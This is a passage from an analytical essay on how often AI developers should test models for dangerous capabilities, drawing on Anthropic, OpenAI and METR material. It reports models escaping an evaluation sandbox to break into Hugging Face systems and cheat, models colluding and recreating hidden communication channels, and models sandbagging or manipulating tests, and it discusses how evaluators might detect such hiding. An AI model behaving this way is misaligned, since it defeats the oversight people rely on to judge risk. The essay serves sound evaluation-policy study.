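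The researchers also needed several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error across their forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. They did not try the method on safety tests. It also requires correct, clearly explained solutions, and for a dangerous skill, someone would have to write those solutions and keep them secure.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to predict how well models would write software as agents once trained to use the necessary tools. To test a model before that training, they replayed a stronger agent's successful attempt, stopped just before the edit that finally fixed the program, and gave the model up to 16 tries at supplying an edit that worked. The resulting ranking of ten models almost exactly matched their ranking after full training, with a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would be perfect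 agreement.

This could help a developer decide which unfinished models to examine first. But a ranking does not show whether the best model is dangerous, and ten models are a small sample. The method also needs a stronger agent that can already do the task, so it would be of little use to the developer of the first model with a new dangerous ability, unless human experts could record successful attempts instead.

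### False assurance

Critics can reasonably object that a series of passed tests may make people overconfident. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous capability, and uses a test that detects such a capability half the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance falls to about 11% after one pass and about 1.5% after four independent passes. But if the test would miss the same capabilities every time, the chance stays at about 11% however often the model passes. A developer who wrongly treated the four results as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

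A single test can also give false assurance, which lasts longer if nobody revisits the result. The better remedy is to describe each result accurately, including its date, the methods used and the period for which the developer relies on it. The deployment window in Clymer and colleagues' scheme sets such a period, after which the old result no longer counts. The developer should also explain what has changed since the previous round, because a new pass adds very little if nothing has.

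Results are also often less clear than a pass or a fail. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, the employee who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy wrote in a personal post that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. The employee called this the "grey zone" and predicted that developers would stay in it for a long time.

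This makes a simple pass less meaningful, but it is also a reason to keep checking. A developer who must repeatedly argue that a model is safe may notice when the argument no longer holds, even if nobody can prove that the model is dangerous.

### Time taken from better tests

Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because frequent checks take up the time of people who could be improving the tests. The formula for average delay shows when such a change reduces the delay. Suppose a hurried test every three months has a 50% chance of finding a capability, and each evaluation takes one month. The average delay is then 5.5 months, and a test every six months needs an 80% chance to match it. If the hurried test has more than a two-thirds chance, even a perfect test every six months has a longer average delay.

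Repeating a test helps less when its misses share a cause. If a hurried test can find only half of all dangerous capabilities, repeating it will never find the rest, so a slower test that can find 60% will eventually catch more. Many known failures of fine-tuning are of this kind, so Anthropic had a good argument for spending more time on methods, although it did not show how much this improved its tests.

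In the post, the Anthropic employee argues more broadly against rigid commitments. The company's safety staff often carry out these commitments, and they may have to put compliance ahead of more important work. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. If this happened with testing, a company could finish every round on time and learn very little.

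Developers can save time by testing in stages. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could start with a simple test, such as multiple-choice questions, and run the full test only if the model did well. But this adds another way to miss a capability. If the simple test catches 90% of dangerous models and the full test catches 80% of those, the two together catch 72%.

Some tests are also expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. Hints might reduce the number of attempts needed. When they tested very weak models on two sets of difficult questions, one attempt per question with hints ranked the models about as accurately as five or six without. They suggest that starting an agent partway through a successful attempt could help in a similar way, but they have not tested this.

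### What if nothing follows from an alarm?

A check protects people only if the developer acts on the result. The time the developer takes to respond adds to the delay, so if a six-month schedule finds a capability after four months on average and new safeguards take three more, people are exposed for an average of seven months. On this view, a testing schedule is useful only if the developer has promised in advance how it will respond.

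GovAI notes that Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its policy when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The employee who led the rewrite argues that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors continued, and could look like a false alarm while the evidence was still unclear.

The post gives a different account of how such policies reduce risk. A company that has publicly said which safeguards a model needs will work to avoid the embarrassment of not having them. According to the author, this pressure got many parts of Anthropic to cooperate, which made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. The author is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

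This example shows that a warning can be useful even without a pause. But it also supports the critics, because Anthropic's safeguards followed from a policy that required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Without a specific commitment like this, a developer has to decide how to respond after the warning, when delay is most expensive.

Even with such a promise, a developer may leave much to judgement. Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that three more months of better elicitation would take Claude 3 Opus past one of its warning lines. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a reader asked how high the estimate would have to be before the company treated the line as already crossed.

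An employee who had contributed to the estimates thought it reasonable to continue almost regardless of the number. The employee said that the warning lines were already below the company's limits, and that those limits left a 6x buffer before real danger. Pausing would disrupt other projects, and the company could use the time to prepare safeguards or harder tests. The employee also expected the company to repeat the tests early if it developed a new method that seemed likely to set off an alarm.

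The employee thought tying pauses to the estimates would distort them, presumably because forecasters would know a high estimate could stop their colleagues' work. The estimates were more useful for deciding where to invest in research. That is a fair reason not to make forecasts binding, but it means relying more on the buffers.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors continuously investigate whether a developer's safety case still holds and revoke its certification if new evidence undermines it. A developer that needed the certification to keep its model in use would then have to respond to a bad result, even if it had not promised to.

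## Why can elapsed time miss the point at which a model becomes dangerous?

Testing every six months limits how long a new danger can go unnoticed, but not how much a model can improve in that time. Testing on a fixed schedule works only if models improve slowly enough that the safety buffer covers their gains between tests, and the pace of improvement varies. Some dangers also grow even when the model doesn't change.

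### Calendar months and training time

Neither calendar time nor training time determines how much a model has learned. Calendar time runs from one evaluation to the next, whether or not anyone is training a model. Training time is the number of days a particular training run has lasted.

Suppose two developers each train a model for 60 days, one on 10,000 chips and the other on 40,000 of the same kind. If all the chips are equally busy, the second model receives four times as much compute, which is one full step of Anthropic's old compute trigger. Faster chips or a more efficient training method would increase the difference.

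If a single training run uses compute at a steady rate, its total compute grows by a larger factor on an early day than on a late one. The total quadruples between day 5 and day 20, and again between day 20 and day 80. A developer who tested every 30 days would run no tests in the first period and two in the second.

What a model learns from a given amount of compute also depends on the training data and method. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. A month of reinforcement learning on programming problems might therefore bring a model much closer to a threshold for hacking while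 barely changing its skill in biology.

A developer can also complete several training runs between two tests. In 2026, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A developer that tested only in June and December could have finished training all three between tests. The dates do not show how often Anthropic tested these models.

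### How much can change in six months?

In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic gives an example of AI progress doubling in speed. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, one year brings two years' worth of progress, so effective compute grows by 9 × 9, or 81 times.

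If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* in a year, it grows by *G*^(*t*/12) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's two figures.

| Growth per year | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to grow 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1.2x | 1.7x | 3x | 9.8 months |
| 81x | 1.4x | 3x | 9x | 4.9 months |

At the normal pace, a model tested every six months would gain 3x between tests, which is within the 6x buffer that Anthropic used in 2023. At double that pace it would gain 9x, and could go from just below the alarm level to past the danger level before the next test. The original three-month interval would have been safer, because even at the doubled pace the model would gain only 3x between tests. With a six-month interval, the buffer is too small once growth exceeds 36x a year, about 1.6 times the normal pace.

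This calculation covers only the calendar trigger. Anthropic's policy in 2024 and 2025 also called for a full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute. At the normal pace, that gain would take 7.6 months, so the six-month calendar trigger would come first. At the doubled pace, it would take 3.8 months, so the compute trigger would come first if someone was measuring effective compute. The six-month interval and the 6x buffer never applied together, because Anthropic dropped the buffer when it lengthened the interval.

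In its report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), close to the doubled pace in the illustration. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute, and it attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

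These estimates cannot be converted directly into effective compute, but a rough conversion is possible if the normal pace is 9x a year and index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Under those assumptions, 1.9 times the normal pace gives about 8x growth in six months, and the ends of the confidence interval give about 5x and 22x. Only the 5x figure fits within a 6x buffer.

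Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's own overall judgement was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can do little to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that other developers could learn from the details how to go faster, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

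Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends partly on the pace of AI progress. A model can cross it by fully substituting for the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

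A test on a single day cannot measure a rate, so Anthropic has to compare models over a period. Unless it predicts the acceleration in advance, it can recognise only afterwards that the threshold has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

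### Gains without a larger training run

Anthropic kept the six-month rule to catch post-training enhancements, for which it had no metric, so a new model's effective compute is not quite what a calendar trigger is meant to track. One way to compare the gains from these enhancements with a safety buffer is to estimate how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount.

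Even a modest gain matters on that scale. Anthropic's 2023 scheme allowed for a fourfold increase between tests and left a margin of 1.5x beyond that. Any combination of new methods worth more than 1.5x in training compute would use up that margin, however long it took to develop.

Anthropic tried to allow for such gains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Its evaluators had to consider that customers might modify a model through the company's fine-tuning service in the months after a test, or that thieves might steal and improve it. But the company said that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

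METR has some evidence on how much agent software alone can matter. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it moved its tests from its own software to a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute and ran five models on the same tasks under both. OpenAI's GPT-4o could manage tasks about 1.5 times as long with the old software as with the new, and o3 about 1.2 times as long. METR found that both models scored significantly higher with the old software, which for some reason seemed to bring out slightly more of their ability.

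A 1.5-fold difference in task length is not the same as a 1.5-fold difference in training compute. The difference also almost disappeared when METR tested three models, including these two, on a larger set of tasks. Still, a software change that nobody intended as an improvement can alter the score of an unchanged model, and examining the model's weights would not reveal this.

### Task lengths as a measure of pace

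METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

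| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0x | 4.2x |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |

In six months, task length can therefore grow by a little less than a factor of two or by more than a factor of four, depending on which models are included in the trend. The November figure implies slower growth than the January estimate for models since 2024, but METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks between the two, so the difference does not show that progress slowed.

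The choice of tasks has a large effect on the estimated doubling time. METR had previously estimated it at 165 days for the period since 2023. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and the estimate fell to 131 days. Its figures for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from people doing them, and METR estimated the rest.

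METR then found a mistake in its statistical method. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that an unnecessary term had distorted the curves and that removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The trends changed less. A chart of METR's corrected data by the writer Dror Poleg shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

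A larger uncertainty comes from METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, which are often wrong by a factor of two or three. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The method can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had been making the fitted curve too shallow.

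Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore not be real. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR later warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

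### Longer tasks are not the same as danger

Even a precise time horizon would not show how close a model was to a dangerous threshold. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR expects a model's horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

In biology, estimates of how much a model raises risk can differ greatly depending on whether people are tested on written protocols or laboratory work. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of steps in a real laboratory.

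In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's chart, extrapolated, would have predicted. If dangerous work is as messy as ordinary research, a six-month interval may be safer than the benchmark figures imply.

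Some dangerous work, such as cyberattacks, is less messy. Cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, and an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so training can improve the relevant skills more quickly. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months. A single interval between checks for all dangers may therefore be too long for hacking and shorter than necessary for biology.

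### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

These calculations assume smooth growth. If an ability can appear abruptly, a model may be far below the threshold at one test and far above it at the next, whatever the average pace of growth. The evidence for abrupt gains is strongest for individual tasks, while averages over many tasks change more gradually.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on the six publicly available tasks that the older model did not always solve.

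| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Getting a language model to solve programming contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a faulty part of a model | 50% | 100% |
| Judging which of several options does worse | 0% | 0% |

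METR added the two models to its tracker about two months apart, so a change of this size could fit within either of Anthropic's old calendar intervals. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks. The new model seemed particularly good at problems where it could keep improving a measurable result.

This comparison covers only six tasks and two finished models. Tests of checkpoints between them might have shown a steady rise. But the example shows that an overall trend may reveal little about one skill. Opus 4.6's gains on a handful of tasks also affected its overall score. Without the public tasks, its horizon was about 7 hours instead of 12.

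METR's statistical model assumes that success changes gradually. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

For Opus 4.6, METR's results imply a *β* of about 0.6. Suppose a dangerous task takes a person 12 hours, and the time horizon of leading models grows from 3 hours to 12 in about six months, the fastest pace in METR's January estimates. The predicted chance of success then rises from 30% to 50%. A developer who set its alarm at 10% would have been warned well before the chance reached 50%.

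That figure is an average over tasks of the same length, and single tasks often behave differently. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average can therefore rise smoothly while single tasks switch from constant failure to constant success. If a catastrophe depends on one difficult step, the developer needs to know whether the model can do that step.

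There is also evidence that abilities that seem to appear suddenly were developing beforehand. Snell and colleagues found earlier signs of them by fine-tuning small models, and van Adrichem and colleagues found them by giving models hints. These results suggest that some jumps appear because the tests are too hard to detect partial progress. Both methods depended on choosing the right task in advance.

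Missing measurements can make gradual progress look like a jump. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress stepped up once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the company's unreleased models makes the acceleration look more continuous. Outsiders who see only released models are therefore more likely than the developer to see a jump.

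Reinforcement learning complicates any attempt to extrapolate. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase it so quickly. The November update reports that the exponential trend has not broken, but that results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

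A developer cannot conclude from an overall trend that a particular ability will arrive gradually. The comparison between the two Claude models shows that performance on a single task can change greatly within a few months. None of these results come from tracking a dangerous ability from one checkpoint to the next during a reinforcement-learning run, so they don't show how much warning a developer would get during one.

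### More danger from the same model

A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. In an explainer for CSIS, Carter Musheno treats danger as a relationship between a model's skills, the person using it, the steps that person must complete and the surroundings. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same.

The clearest case is when a company gives a model more access. One of Anthropic's 2026 thresholds covers AI systems that could sabotage important work if they had harmful aims. To meet it, the systems must have a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively, and people must also rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could give an existing model such access in a day by connecting it to the systems that train and test the next model. The model would get the same score on a capability test as it did the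 week before, but it could do much more damage.

Tools can have a similar effect. A model that can suggest commands but not run them needs a person to carry out each step of an attack. If the developer connects it to a command line and the internet, it may be able to carry out the whole attack itself. The evaluators might have tested it with the same tools, but they may not know what customers will connect to it later.

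Safeguards can fail just as quickly. If someone publishes a reliable way to get past a model's refusals, every user who reads it gains access to abilities that only a few had before. Some barriers are outside the developer's control. Musheno points to DNA synthesis companies, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If that screening weakened, a model's advice could become more useful to an attacker even though nobody had changed the model or its safeguards.

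A model's danger also depends on the attacker's resources. In August 2026 researchers reported that they had used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory work, so the same models would do little for a beginner. A well-equipped laboratory could do much more with them, and a model would become more dangerous if such a laboratory gained access to it and had harmful intentions.

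Danger also depends on what a model tends to do. Further training can change its tendencies without improving its skills, and the same model may behave differently when its task or surroundings change. A model that already knows how to break into computers becomes more dangerous if it starts to do so without being asked.

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. This took considerable hacking skill, but the harm also depended on a gap in containment and on the models' tendency to exploit it.

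According to one timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had begun cheating together several weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. The company fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their means of communication. The incident shows that a model's behaviour and surroundings can change within days, and that testing can itself create danger. It does not show that OpenAI tested too rarely, because the harm arose during a test.

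### A model that begins to hide between checks

The hardest case for any schedule is a model that gains the ability to conceal what it can do. In January it may not recognise that evaluators are testing it, or may not be able to plan a convincing failure. By July it may be able to do both. In that case, the evaluators can rely on the January result but not the July one, even though they used the same method.

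Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that AI models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that developers should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence once those systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. A model might then influence both its own score and how people interpret that score.

More frequent checks help only if the dangerous ability appears before the model starts hiding it. Suppose the ability is visible for *w* months before then, and the developer tests every *T* months. If the ability is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the chance that a test begins during those *w* months is *w*/*T*, up to 100%. If the ability is visible for two months, testing every six months gives a one in three chance, and testing every three months gives two in three. If the model can already hide the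 ability when it first appears, *w* is zero and no interval is short enough to catch it.

A later check can then falsely reassure evaluators. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 5%. But if the model has learned to hide its dangerous capabilities and the test now detects them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. Evaluators who did not know about the change would still report about 5%, less than a third of the real risk.

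Redwood Research discusses several signs that might reveal such a change. A model's score could fall below what earlier models would lead evaluators to expect, because it would be hard for a model to adjust its failures to fit a smooth curve. It could also fail easy questions while answering hard ones correctly. A model that held back on only a few important tasks would stand out more, while one that held back widely would be more likely to lose the habit through ordinary training. Another possible sign is a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers written by people and how well it answers on its own.

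All of these signs depend on knowing what normal performance looks like. Redwood Research cautions that many abilities may not follow predictable trends, and the results for Opus 4.6 support this. If an honest model can go from 0% to 100% on one task and stay at 0% on another, a single unexpected zero is weak evidence of deception. The problem is worse for unfamiliar skills, such as a model's ability to fool a system that monitors its internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

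When Redwood Research published this analysis, it thought models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning and probably could not do it reliably. The experiments on artificial sandbagging also suggest that fine-tuning on the right task can often undo the sandbagging. An evaluator who adds such training after a model starts hiding an ability may still recover that ability, but repeating an older test that used only prompts probably would not recover it.

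### Can smooth trends make a fixed interval workable?

Supporters of a calendar trigger can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that overall progress has been fairly regular, even though individual skills may jump. METR found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. A developer does not need to predict every advance if it can set an interval short enough for the fastest growth it considers plausible.

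The arithmetic is simple. Let *b* be the safety buffer, *G* the yearly growth in effective compute and *d* the number of months that an evaluation takes. The longest safe interval in months is:

*T* = 12 × (log *b* / log *G*) − *d*

With a 6x buffer and evaluations that take a month, this gives an interval of 8.8 months at Anthropic's normal pace and 3.9 months at the doubled pace. Even at three times the normal pace, the top of METR's range for Anthropic, the interval is 2.3 months. Testing every two months would be demanding and might lead to hurried tests, but it would be possible. The calculation assumes that evaluators bring out everything the model can do, so a cautious developer would need a shorter interval or a larger buffer.

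This reply works as long as the developer has a good estimate of the highest plausible pace, but recent forecasts seem to have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. At 1.3 times the normal pace, the longest safe interval would be about 6.5 months, so a six-month rule would have looked adequate. At METR's estimate of 1.9, the longest safe interval would be about 4.2 months.

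A developer might not quickly notice that progress has sped up. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress had accelerated since October 2025, and its staff took 11 weeks to investigate, with access to unpublished data. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but it was not confident of this, having changed its mind several times during the work.

A larger buffer or a shorter interval would allow for some of these errors. Neither would help if a company gave a model access to sensitive systems the day after it passed a test, or if the model had already learned to hide the ability the next test was meant to find.

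## What could decide when to test, besides the calendar?

Developers could decide when to run a full fine-tuning check based on something more closely related to the danger than the date: a measure of how far a model has advanced, the results of cheaper tests, changes in how people train or use the model, or forecasts of what the next check will find.

### Effective compute

A compute trigger depends on effective compute, which developers cannot observe directly and have to infer from performance. For example, they can infer it from the model's pretraining loss on text that was not in its training data.

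Suppose a developer has trained several models by the same method with increasing amounts of compute. Their losses usually lie close to a curve of this form:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *α* set the height and steepness of the curve. The developer fits the curve to the older models, trains a new model by a better method, and works out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute.

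The estimate of effective compute growth depends on the loss floor, which nobody knows. Suppose two older models had losses of 0.90 and 0.80, the second used 16 times the compute of the first, and a new model reaches 0.76. If the floor is 0.4, effective compute has grown 3.7x since the second model. If it is 0.6, the growth is 4.6x. If fourfold growth triggers a full check, the new model would need one in the second case but not in the first. Data from more models would narrow the range.

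In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a closely related measure as an industry standard. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss above) of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. A loss trigger could therefore prompt a check at the right time, but evaluators might still test for the wrong capabilities.

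The trigger's main weakness is that it misses gains made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improved what models could do without lowering their perplexity. A developer that taught an existing model to reason, or gave it better agent software, would not set off the trigger.

Developers can reduce this problem by using benchmark scores instead of loss. They plot older models' scores against compute and estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model's score. If they test the finished model with its tools, the estimate includes post-training gains. But the estimate can vary widely between benchmarks. Suppose reinforcement learning improves a model's programming as much as 10 times the compute would have, and its biology as much as 1.5 times. The average on a logarithmic scale is 3.9x, just below a fourfold trigger,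 even though programming, the skill most relevant to hacking, is far above it.

Outsiders would also struggle to enforce such a rule. Pachocki notes that developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different test and training data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's numbers because they come from its internal code. Perplexity still has an advantage over raw compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

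OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set successive capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one.

### Cheap tests, run often

A sharp change in the quick indicators that some developers track during training can also trigger a full check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these indicators in real time, although this is not yet established practice. To save effort, a developer can start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the model scores close to a level of concern.

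METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, also begins with low-cost evaluations. It sets a threshold for general capability as well as thresholds for specific hazards, so a developer can put off the expensive tests until its models are capable enough to warrant them.

The tests have to leave room for improvement, because a model that already scores above 95% can never trigger a rule that calls for a full check after a five-point jump. Harder questions fix this for a while, and partial credit can reveal progress on tasks no model can yet finish. Neither helps much with a new kind of skill. The Forum's report warns that a model may gain an ability such as operating a computer while appearing weaker on traditional benchmarks, so experts have to judge whether the new ability changes the risk.

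Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests a week, and each has a 1% chance of showing a jump by chance, at least one will do so in about 18% of weeks, or nine or ten weeks a year. A full check after each false alarm would take up most of the evaluators' time. They can rerun a suspicious test before acting on it, which adds a short delay.

Sandbagging is a more serious problem. If a low score on the quick test is enough to avoid a full check, a model only has to underperform on the quick test. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research area for which it was still developing advanced evaluations. Evaluators could fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions before the quick test, since a single demonstration undid the sandbagging of Taylor and colleagues' model Cedar. This would work much less well on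 a model like Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. Evaluators therefore need to do some full checks even when scores on the quick test are low.

### Events

Some changes are reasons to test a model regardless of its latest scores. A developer can require a full check when it finishes a stage of training, gives the model new tools, lets more of its staff use the model, or releases it to the public. These triggers suit dangers that depend on access, which cannot be detected from a model's loss.

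OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a rule of this type that the company now has. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the world, its own reliability matters more, so evidence that was enough for one stage may not be enough for the next.

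A planned training run can also trigger testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessment and research teams jointly identifying runs that might produce a large jump in capabilities. They consider whether the model is meant for a major launch, whether it uses a significantly better algorithm, what kinds of input it can handle and how much compute it will need. Some developers exempt runs below a set amount of compute, unless the model is specialised in something like biological sequences.

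All this relies on the developer's judgement. Developers can usually skip the full assessment for a model they expect to stay well below the frontier, and the Forum's report treats the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. If that expectation is wrong, they may never run the test that would have shown the mistake. Commercial pressure also tempts developers to describe a large update as a small one.

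Developers can limit this discretion by setting numerical triggers in advance. Suppose a company promises a new check after any "substantial expansion" of internal use, and the number of employees using a model grows from 50 to 900 over several months, with no substantial jump in any single week. A rule that requires a check when the number passes 500 leaves less to argue about.

Outside events, such as a published jailbreak, a better fine-tuning method or an accident, can also trigger a test, but they are harder to list. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That was a sensible response, but an incident is a poor trigger to depend on because testing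 starts only after the harm has happened.

### Forecasts of the next result

A developer could instead base the date of each check on the result of the last one. The closer the model was to a capability threshold, the sooner the next check would be.

The formula for the longest safe interval still applies, with the remaining distance in place of the safety buffer. The remaining distance is the factor by which effective compute could still grow before the model became dangerous. The table assumes that each evaluation takes one month and uses the two growth rates from Anthropic's example.

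| Remaining distance | Months until the next check at the normal pace | Months at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| 3x | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2x | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.5x | 1.2 | 0.1 |

In the last row, at double the pace, evaluators would have to start testing again about three days after measuring the distance. No testing schedule can work at that point, so the developer would have to stop improving the model or treat it as already dangerous.

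Forecasts can also be probabilities, like Anthropic's 30% estimate for Claude 3 Opus and autonomy. If that risk was spread evenly over the three months it covered, keeping it below 10% would have required retesting within about 27 days.

A forecast can be no better than the measurement it starts from. If weak elicitation makes a model look half as advanced as it is, an apparent distance of 3x is really 1.5x. At the normal pace, the developer would plan to test again in five months instead of a little over one. Tying test dates to forecasts could also distort the forecasts, much as tying pauses to them could. A developer should therefore use forecasts only to bring checks forward, not to postpone them.

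### Outside assessment of the training run

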